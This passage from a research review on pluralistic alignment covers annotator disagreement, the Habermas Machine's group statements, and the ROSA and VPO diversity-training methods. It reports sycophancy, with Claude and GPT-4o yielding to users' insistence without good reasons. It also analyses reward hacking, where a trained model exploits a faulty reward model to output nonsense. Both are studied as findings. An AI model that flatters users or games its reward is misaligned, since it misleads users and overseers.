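In the theory that Mukherjee and colleagues build on, the margin of error for a group's rewards shrinks only as that group supplies more comparisons. A pessimistic rule that subtracts this margin from the reward will therefore penalize answers most when only a small group has rated them. The uncertainty is real, so the penalty is working as intended, but it still affects minorities most. Pooling data about shared tastes, as SharedRep-RLHF does, would reduce the penalty.

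### How often people disagree, and about what

Two studies from June 2026 examine the human judgements that such methods start from. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

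Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these disputes. The annotators also marked the words that led to their decision, and in 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped substantially. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed, apparently because they noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds.

The researchers then trained three classifiers, one of which learned each annotator's labels separately. On disputed posts, each classifier's predictions matched the majority label about 70% of the time. The per-annotator classifier averaged its predictions across annotators at the end, which may have removed the minority views it had learned. On the hateful-or-offensive posts, the classifier trained on majority labels was the most confident in its mistakes, with an average confidence of 0.71 compared with 0.50 for the per-annotator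 classifier.

A majority vote discards the minority's answer, whether strict or lenient, while a veto always keeps the strictest answer. If a moderation system removed every post that at least one annotator called hate speech, it would remove all 405 of those disputed posts. The study can't show whether that would be right, because with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues can't separate real differences in values from chance. They also didn't test reward models or language models trained on human feedback.

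In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in Malaysia which answers they would accept, instead of making them pick one. Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, the country's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak included. For each of 107 prompts about local issues, three of the 20 participants judged three AI answers. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority.

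This figure mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept answers. They accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. Their written reasons suggest, however, that they weren't choosing at random. Chua and colleagues note that the AI answers sometimes converged on safe or hedged positions, so two acceptable answers weren't always very different. The twenty participants can't represent Malaysia, and the researchers didn't train a model on their judgements.

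The study still helps us judge agreement rules, because it shows how much depends on the threshold. Requiring two of the three people to accept an answer would leave a choice of answers on 85 prompts, while requiring all three would leave a choice on only 23. The stricter rule would remove many answers that two of the three people accepted, as well as those that only a minority liked.

Neither study measures how pessimistic training changes a model's answers, and a brief search found none that directly measures its effect on answers a minority prefers. The win rates for MaxMin-RLHF come closest, but they concern a rule designed to protect groups. To test the effect directly, a researcher could use ratings that record who gave them, training one ensemble on random portions of the ratings and another with one member per group. For each ensemble, the researcher would then tune one language model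 on the mean score and another on the lowest. Counting how often each model gives the minority's favourite answer would show whether pessimism suppresses it, and whether the cause is the use of the lowest score or the way the developer divided the raters.

### Preferences that should not count

Some answers that a minority prefers should disappear. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should set a floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let models adapt to different values only above it. A model shouldn't help with a bribe even if bribery is normal where the user lives. The floor would also apply to answers that a majority prefers. Kazeev and Phan point out that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and a model that tried to please them would repeat the error.

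Such a floor excludes answers based on their content, whereas an agreement rule depends on how many people object. The floor can therefore remove a popular falsehood and keep an unpopular poem. Deciding what belongs in the floor is difficult. Kazeev and Phan discuss the objection that their floor is itself a product of one culture, and they acknowledge that laws can be unjust. People disagree about which answers on abortion or religion are legitimate, as well as about which they prefer.

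Removing an answer may also have side effects. Suppose a developer bans B in the three-answer example but still maximises the worst-off group's average. The minority values A at 0 and C at 0.45, so every A now lowers the minority's average, and the model gives C every time. The majority still loses its favourite, A, because of the minority's scores, even though B is banned. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide whether the minority's low score for A should count, which is harder than banning B.

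A veto may also be justified on behalf of the majority. The worst-off-group rule mixes A and B evenly, however large each group is. If only 1% of people wanted B, the rule would still give B half the time, and the other 99% would then get an answer they see no value in. Judging each answer by its lowest value would block B and give everyone C.

The worst-off-group rule could also block B if B did the majority real harm and the scores showed it. In the example, C becomes the best choice once the majority values B at less than about −0.22. But human comparisons may not reveal how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, though two can be enough under some conditions. Without knowing how strongly people feel, a developer may not be able to tell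 whether the majority finds B dull or dangerous, so a veto is the safer choice.

Who bears the harm also matters. If a model tells a crude joke only to people who like crude jokes, those who dislike it lose nothing, and letting them veto it would only make the model blander. Instructions for making a poison can hurt people who never asked for them, so giving each group its own answers would not protect those people. Gârbacea argues for personal models but would keep the same safety limits for every user.

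## Group statements written to win broad agreement

A chatbot can give different people different answers, but a committee or a citizens' assembly often has to agree on a single text. Agreement is then the goal rather than a safety measure. The best-known system for this task is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

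### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Most groups had five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each question went through these steps:

1. Each person spent five minutes writing a private opinion, which averaged 65 words.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters turned the opinions into 16 candidate statements.
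3. A smaller reward model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system did this several times, and the participants then ranked the resulting statements themselves.
5. Participants wrote private critiques of the statement that won their vote, and the system used these to produce revised statements in the same way.
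6. Participants ranked the revised statements and chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one always wins. In the earlier example of the three jokes, the rule would therefore pick the sharp joke that most raters preferred, not the safe one that ordinary reward fitting ranks first.

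Under the Schulze method, one dissenter can't block a statement, and the rule itself favours compromise less than ordinary reward fitting does. Its result also doesn't depend on how many near-copies of a statement there are. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many near-copies, which can distort ordinary reward fitting. But the Schulze method always produces a winner, even if the group dislikes every candidate, so the system never abstains.

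### The average against the lowest score

An earlier version of the system used predicted scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, combined each person's predicted agreement *u* with a formula from welfare economics:

group score = (average of *u*^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the least satisfied people count. The formula gives the plain average when α is 0, approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, and approaches the lowest score as α grows without limit. An invented example shows how the choice of α could affect blandness.

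| Statement | Predicted agreement of five people | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 7, 7, 6, 6, 2 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2 |
| Vague | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

Only the lowest score selects the vague statement. Unlike maximising the worst-off group's average reward, it takes the minimum separately for each statement.

When Bakker and colleagues tested all three rules on real groups, however, no rule reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was the opposite of what was intended, as statements chosen by the average score pleased the least satisfied member more than statements chosen by the lowest score. With nine comparisons, that could be chance. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raised the lowest score, which would leave little for the other rules to improve. The test measured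 agreement, so it can't show whether one rule produced vaguer text.

The researchers also tested whether the statements won approval by being so bland that anyone would accept them. They sometimes left out one or two of the five opinions without telling anyone. On a seven-point scale, people whose opinions were included agreed with the statement 0.47 points more than people whose opinions were left out, though the two groups rated its quality about equally. Statements that suited everyone would have drawn equal agreement from both groups, so these must have reflected the opinions to some extent.

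### Did agreement come from vaguer text?

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for winning statements, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

A group of 155 raters who had not taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. This is evidence against blandness, at least relative to amateur mediators. The machine's statements were also 20% longer, at 126 words against 105, which may partly explain why they were rated more informative. The raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better than the mediators' did, but saw no difference in how well the two included the minority view.

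Those ratings cover only statements written before any critiques. To see what critiques changed, the researchers used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no", and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the weight of their opinions rose from 0.29 in the initial statements to 0.36 in the revised ones.

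Participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the sample. In another experiment, everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored some of them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the preference wasn't just due to the effort of writing critiques. Giving dissenters more weight therefore went along with more approval, the opposite of what we would expect if agreement depended on leaving dissent out.

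But the weight of 0.36 doesn't show how dissent entered the text, because a statement that reports disagreement can get the same score as one that is only softer. Suppose most of a group supports a sugar tax. "We support the tax, but some of us fear it will hurt poor families" would sit somewhat closer to the middle of the line than plain support. "A tax could have a part to play" might too, though it mentions no dissent.

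A group statement can be specific and still hide dissent, as in an example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, to reduce pollution and deaths. Another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. The 2022 system wrote that current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. Its statement kept the first person's reasons but left out the idea of lowering limits, which two of the three supported at least in some areas. The system had no critique step in which participants could have objected.

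The follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns of a greater risk in large groups, where seeking endorsement from many people at once might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It proposes working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would find common ground first at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all of them. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. Even so, a view held by one person in ten might have a single supporter at each table, and if the tables' statements left it out, later stages would have no record of it.

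### People's views converged

Tessler and colleagues also asked people their position on each question before and after the discussions. They measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of the group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous one scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

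People answered the same specific question both times, so this result can't be explained just by vague statements being easy to accept. Learning what others thought didn't cause it either, because agreement didn't change in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when human mediators wrote the winning statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI in particular.

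People's opinions became less varied here, whether or not the wording did. This shift also somewhat favoured the larger side. Among groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements leaning that way.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Such shifts can be welcome when people have heard a good argument, but not when they have just given in to a well-written summary.

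People reported no change of view in 60% of discussions, yet in 67% they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. So in at least a quarter of discussions, people who said they hadn't changed their minds still preferred the group's wording. The statement may have put their view more clearly, or it may have been vague enough for people with different views to recognise their own in it.

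### Critics and replies

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system's design makes agreement the only successful outcome, so a group can't finish by discovering that its members have irreconcilable positions. On this reading, Habermas himself thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement, but didn't think they had to reach it. Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write and rate text alone and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees.

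Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that friction between people can reveal the values behind their positions, and that a mediator that removes it may produce a compromise on wording without resolving the conflict. Sætra notes that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more.

The system's designers partly anticipated the first objection. They wrote in 2024 that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues add that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They describe the system's output as a proposal that people can reject, not a binding decision.

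This answers the objection that the method can only express agreement, but there is still no way to report a failure to find common ground, because the voting rule returns the best-ranked candidate however weak its support. Organisers could easily fix this by publishing the spread of participants' endorsement ratings beside the statement, or by declaring no common ground when the ratings fall below a set level.

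The designers concede that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. They reply that privacy may make people more honest, and that face-to-face meetings exclude most of the people a decision affects. They also report that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Those answers concern people's experience of the process, so they don't settle Sætra's question about how participants regard each other.

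Replacing the participants with language models would make the problem worse. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each simulated member one real person's initial answer. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points with models in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Their consensus also didn't indicate whether their answer was right. The Habermas Machine predicts votes without simulating a discussion, and real people vote afterwards. Shao's result is a reason to keep the human vote, although findings from a puzzle with a correct answer may not carry over to political questions.

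### Making disagreement visible

Other systems show the range of a group's views instead of reducing them to one text. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Polis, a platform where people vote on short statements. Polis groups voters by their answers to show where they disagree. A third approach produces a slate, a set of statements that together represent the population proportionally.

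The instructions these systems give to language models can affect blandness as much as the voting rule does. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), which builds slates of statements, instructs the model to write a strong, detailed opinion with a single clear stance and not to list several viewpoints. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) instead instructs the model, in a prompt for choosing a consensus statement, to avoid extreme or polarising framing. A model that follows the second instruction may discard a sharp statement before anyone votes on it.

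*Agora* (2026), a tool for teaching people to find consensus, rates a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Under its scoring guide, an ambiguous line such as "the wage should be fair" may win high support and still deserve a low quality score. Training a system only on endorsement does not discourage such lines.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that ordinary chatbots should also make disagreement visible. On a contested question, they want a model to admit that its view is partial, name the opposing view, and change position only when the user offers a reason. They tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with users who stated a contested view and then insisted on it without new evidence. Claude moved towards the user's view 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%. Coders judged that only 18% of Claude's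 changes and 11% of GPT-4o's rested on good reasons, though they counted ambiguous cases as giving in.

These answers needn't be bland, since a user with strong views may get a strong answer. But each user hears only their own side, so they encounter no disagreement in the conversation, even though the model's answers overall are no less diverse.

When a group needs a single text, a statement of its disagreement can be more specific than a compromise. The speed-limit group could have written that two members wanted lower limits in built-up areas and one thought the current limits were mainly right. All three could accept that as accurate, but they might not choose it if they were asked, as the Habermas Machine's participants were, whether they personally agree with the statement. A statement that reports dissent would have a better chance of winning if members were asked instead whether it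 represents their view fairly.

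## Using disagreement between rewards to widen the range of answers

Unlike a group that has to agree on a single text, a chatbot answers the same prompt many times, so it can satisfy different reward models with different answers. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this idea in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. The method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), uses disagreement within an ensemble of reward models as a reason to give several answers, whereas pessimistic rules would avoid the answers the ensemble disagrees about.

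### The best answer for each reward

For each prompt, the main version of ROSA takes three steps:

1. The model writes several answers.
2. The method draws a reward function, meaning one way of scoring answers, at random from a weighted set.
3. It records the highest score that this reward function gives to any of the answers.

Training raises the average of these highest scores. Each answer's credit is how much the highest score would fall without it. If two answers tie for the highest score, neither gets credit, so repeating a good answer is not rewarded.

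ROSA takes the highest score for each reward function, while worst-case optimization takes the lowest score for each answer. The earlier example of three answers and two groups shows how much the results can differ. One reward function, weighted 60%, scores A at 1 and B at 0. The other, weighted 40%, does the reverse, and both score the compromise, C, at 0.45. The table shows the best solutions without a KL penalty.

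| What training maximises | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of each answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score of each answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Highest score for each reward function, with two answers per prompt | 60% | 40% | 0% |

To see where the 60% comes from, suppose the model gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Two answers include at least one A with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² and at least one B with probability 1 − *p*². The average highest score is therefore

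0.6 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) + 0.4 × (1 − *p*²) = 0.4 + 1.2*p* − *p*²

This peaks at 0.76 when *p* is 0.6. Always giving A scores only 0.60, because a second A adds nothing. The mix would include C only if both reward functions scored it above 0.5.

GX-Chen and colleagues say this variety doesn't lower the expected reward. That is true when the reward functions have equal weights, since A and B are then equally good on average. But with weights of 60% and 40%, a user who sees one answer gets an average score of 0.52 from the mix, compared with 0.60 from a model that always gives A.

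### How the number of samples changes the mix

For equal weights, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that ROSA has exactly one best solution. If each reward function gives 1 to a single answer of its own and 0 to everything else, the model gives all those answers equally often, so with five reward functions each answer appears 20% of the time. The result holds for two or more samples. The chance of finding an answer among the samples rises more slowly as that answer becomes more common, so moving probability from a common answer to a rare one always helps.

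With unequal weights, the best mix depends on the number of samples per prompt. In the 60–40 example, it is 55% and 45% with three samples, and 51% and 49% with eight. With few samples, the best mix can also leave out a small group's answer. Suppose three reward functions have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. With two or three samples, the best mix never includes the smallest group's answer. With four, it includes that answer 11% of the time. A developer who wants the mix to match the population therefore can't just set each weight to the group's share of the population.

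The variety also depends on disagreement about which answer is best. Suppose two equally weighted reward functions both score the river metaphor at 0.9. One scores the calligrapher at 1 and the glacier at 0, and the other does the reverse. With two samples, the best solution gives the river 80% of the time and the others 10% each. If both scored the river at 1, the model would always give the river. ROSA, like taking the lowest score, can't remove a preference that every reward function shares.

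### Results in language models

The clearest demonstration used a small model that wrote sequences of whole numbers. One reward function gave 1 if every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every number had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other gave the opposite scores. The average was zero for every output, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, while with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of consistent sequence. Training on the lower of the two scores would have been even worse for getting consistent sequences, because they would have scored −1 and mixtures 0, so the best model would always have produced a mixture.

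GX-Chen and colleagues then trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 7,500 mathematics problems. They used four reward functions, each of which gave 1 only to correct answers within its own length range. The shortest range was under 400 characters and the longest was over 4,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters. Training with ROSA produced answers in all four ranges, and the model solved as many problems when given several attempts at each.

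Longer answers weren't necessarily richer. On one problem about complex numbers, the short answer had 196 characters and the long one had 4,245. The long one repeated the same calculation several times and added general remarks about the uses of complex numbers. The reward functions rewarded length, and the model reached it by adding bland text.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured both diversity and reward. Its method, VPO, is a special case of ROSA for tasks with several partial scores. VPO trains a model to write three answers in one response, so that later answers can differ from earlier ones. It draws random weightings of the partial scores and rewards the response for its best answer under each.

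They tested it on questions that require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. The partial scores were for finding each relevant paragraph and giving the right answer. The table's best-of-3 and best-of-30 columns show the highest overall score, out of 1, among 3 and 30 answers. Diversity is the average difference between two answers' partial scores, summed over the five scores, so its maximum is 5.

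| Training | Best of 3 | Best of 30 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary, with one fixed score | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Best of several answers, with one fixed score | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Three answers per response, with one fixed score | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| VPO | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Ordinary training removed nearly all the diversity, so 30 answers were hardly better than three. The model that gave three answers per response with a fixed score, a method from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), had the most diversity of the trained models but the lowest scores. This suggests that asking for several answers isn't enough. VPO kept most of the untrained model's diversity and made far more of it useful. On average, its 30 answers included 2.4 distinct ones that earned at least half marks, compared with 1.1 after ordinary training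 and 0.9 before training.

These questions have right answers, so some of the varied answers were mistakes. In a separate run, a single answer scored 0.66 with VPO and 0.74 with ordinary training. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues recommend VPO only for systems that generate many answers and choose among them.

The test on everyday chat requests is closer to the concern about bland assistants, and VPO did not help there. The partial scores came from one reward model and covered qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They almost always rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.95 in VPO's answers. The best of 50 answers scored 0.776 with VPO and 0.779 with ordinary training. A single answer scored 0.700 with VPO, the same as before training, and 0.741 with ordinary training.

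Developers can reward variety without using several reward functions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies each answer's quality score by how much its meaning differs from that of the other answers. This improved results on creative writing, instruction following and mathematics. GX-Chen and colleagues object that such a bonus can favour a worse model over a better one. Suppose a model gives a good answer, worth 1, with probability *p* and a worthless one otherwise. Its average score with the bonus is *p*(1 − *p*), so a model that gives worthless answers half the time scores 0.25, while one that gives them 5% of the time scores only about 0.05. ROSA gives a worthless answer no credit for being different, whereas rewarding entropy, as Soft Preference Learning does, always leaves bad answers some probability.

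### Reward models that match the split among people

ROSA needs a set of reward functions that reflects real differences in taste. An ordinary ensemble doesn't, because reward models trained on the same 60–40 split in preferences all learn to score the majority's answer higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains an ensemble to preserve the split. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer one equals the share of people who do. If 60% of people prefer the sharp joke to the safe one, reward models with 60% of the weight should also prefer it.

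The method needs several ratings of each pair of answers, but not the raters' identities. It trains one reward model on the share of raters who prefer each answer, trains the next on the error that remains, and adjusts the models' weights in the ensemble after each addition. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close. The number of reward models needed depends on how much error the developer accepts and doesn't grow with the number of people.

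They tested this on four datasets, training eight reward models on each. Ensembles of only two to four models matched the split among raters better than any single reward model that always picks one side could. That baseline is easy to beat on divided questions, because if people split 60–40, a model that always picks the majority's answer is off by 0.4, a squared error of 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict the 60%, but training a language model on its scores usually exaggerates the majority preference.

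To preserve the split in the answers users read, the developer would train a separate language model on each reward model and, for every request, pick one at random according to its weight. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users an answer from each model, letting users choose a model, or merging the answers into one consensus statement, though merging would lose the variety. They tested the idea only indirectly, by having the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, but this doesn't show how varied the answers of separately trained language models would be.

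An ensemble of reward models can match how people split on every pair of answers and still never rank first an answer that many people like best. Suppose people rank three answers in all six possible orders equally often. Every pair then splits 50–50, and each answer is the favourite of a third of the people. An ensemble with two equally weighted reward models, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, matches every split, but neither model puts B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of pairs alone can't fix this, and that a developer would need to ask people to rank more than two answers at once.

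They also don't want variety everywhere. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive questions, but they warn that relying too much on refusals makes a system less useful.

### When one reward model is wrong

Crediting the best answer under each reward function is risky when one of the functions is faulty. Suppose five equally weighted reward models all score a sound answer at 0.8. Four of them score a nonsensical answer at 0, but the fifth is flawed and scores it at 1. The nonsensical answer has an average score of 0.2 and a lowest score of 0, so without a KL penalty, a model trained to maximize either would always give the sound answer. Under ROSA's best solution, the model gives the nonsensical answer 6% of the time with two samples per prompt, 28% with four and 40% with eight. One sound answer is enough to earn full credit from the four sound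 reward models, so with more samples, the model can use others to exploit the flaw in the fifth.

GX-Chen and colleagues see ROSA as a remedy for overoptimization. A model that commits to one answer may be repeating a reward model's mistake, while a model that spreads its answers across plausible rewards is likely to include a good one. They tested this on mathematics problems with eight judges each, where six, three or only one of the judges accepted the correct answer. Over several attempts, ROSA was more likely to produce at least one correct answer than training on the judges' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus the standard deviation. It also did better on AIME 2025 problems, which it was not trained on.

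The test was very hard for the pessimistic rules. At least two of the eight judges were always wrong, so no answer could satisfy all of them. Every answer's lowest score was zero, which left the model nothing to learn from. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean failed differently. A correct answer accepted by three judges scored 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11, below the 0 for an answer that no judge accepted. Pessimism helped in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, where the reward models had all learned from the same labels and were much less likely to contradict each other this completely.

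Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct also hides the harm that wrong answers can do. Suppose the five wrong judges each accept a different wrong answer that the model can learn to predict. With eight samples, ROSA's best solution gives the correct answer only 27% of the time, yet at least one of the eight attempts is correct 92% of the time. That may be good enough if a proof checker picks the final answer, but it would be dangerous if each attempt were medical advice to a different person.

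Halpern and colleagues offer a partial safeguard, removing reward models that disagree unusually often with people. They prove that this need not worsen calibration much. For example, a perfectly calibrated ensemble can drop every member that disagrees with people more than 11 times as often as the best possible reward model does. Those members have at most 10% of the weight, and removing them adds a squared error of at most 0.01.

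This safeguard finds unusual reward models, which may include the only one that represents a small minority. It may also miss a faulty reward model, because Halpern and colleagues measure disagreement on answers from the model before tuning. A reward model could match people's judgments of all those answers and still overrate a strange answer that appears only after training.

### Variety among answers that pass a safety check

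A developer can combine the two approaches by using pessimism to decide which answers are acceptable and ROSA to encourage variety among them. Several safety models would score each answer for harm. The score under each reward function *R* would then be

*R*(answer) if the lowest safety score is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The mathematics experiment with different answer lengths already has this form, with correctness in place of safety. A wrong answer received no reward, however well its length suited one of the reward functions.

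The requirement should stay outside the random weighting. In another of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' tests, a model had to get through a maze, collecting gold and diamonds and avoiding lava. A route that missed the exit scored zero on everything, so no weighting could make it worthwhile. But avoiding lava was only one of the weighted scores, so a route through lava could still earn credit when that score's random weight was low. If lava stands for serious harm, a route through it should also score zero on everything.

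Even with a strict check, ROSA would put little pressure on a model to stop producing unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives each of two safe answers 45% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. Two equally weighted reward functions each give 1 to a different safe answer and 0 to everything else. With eight samples per prompt, the highest score under each reward function averages 0.992. Removing the unsafe answer raises this only to 0.996, because the other samples nearly always include both safe answers. The developer would need to penalise every unsafe answer separately or block unsafe answers before users see them.

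If the safety models score only harm, a strange metaphor should pass as easily as a familiar one. Cohen's proposal to be pessimistic only about chosen questions follows the same principle. But harmless nonsense that exploits a faulty reward model would pass too. Requiring a minimum score from every reward model would stop it, but could also block an answer that only a minority likes.

Knowing who gave the ratings would help tell a minority's favourite from nonsense. A developer could train three reward models on each group's ratings, take the lowest of the three scores as that group's score, and then apply ROSA across the groups. If only one of a group's three models overrated nonsense, the group's score for it would stay low. If all three scored an unusual joke highly, the joke would earn credit even if every other group disliked it. Neither GX-Chen and colleagues nor Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues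 tested this combination.
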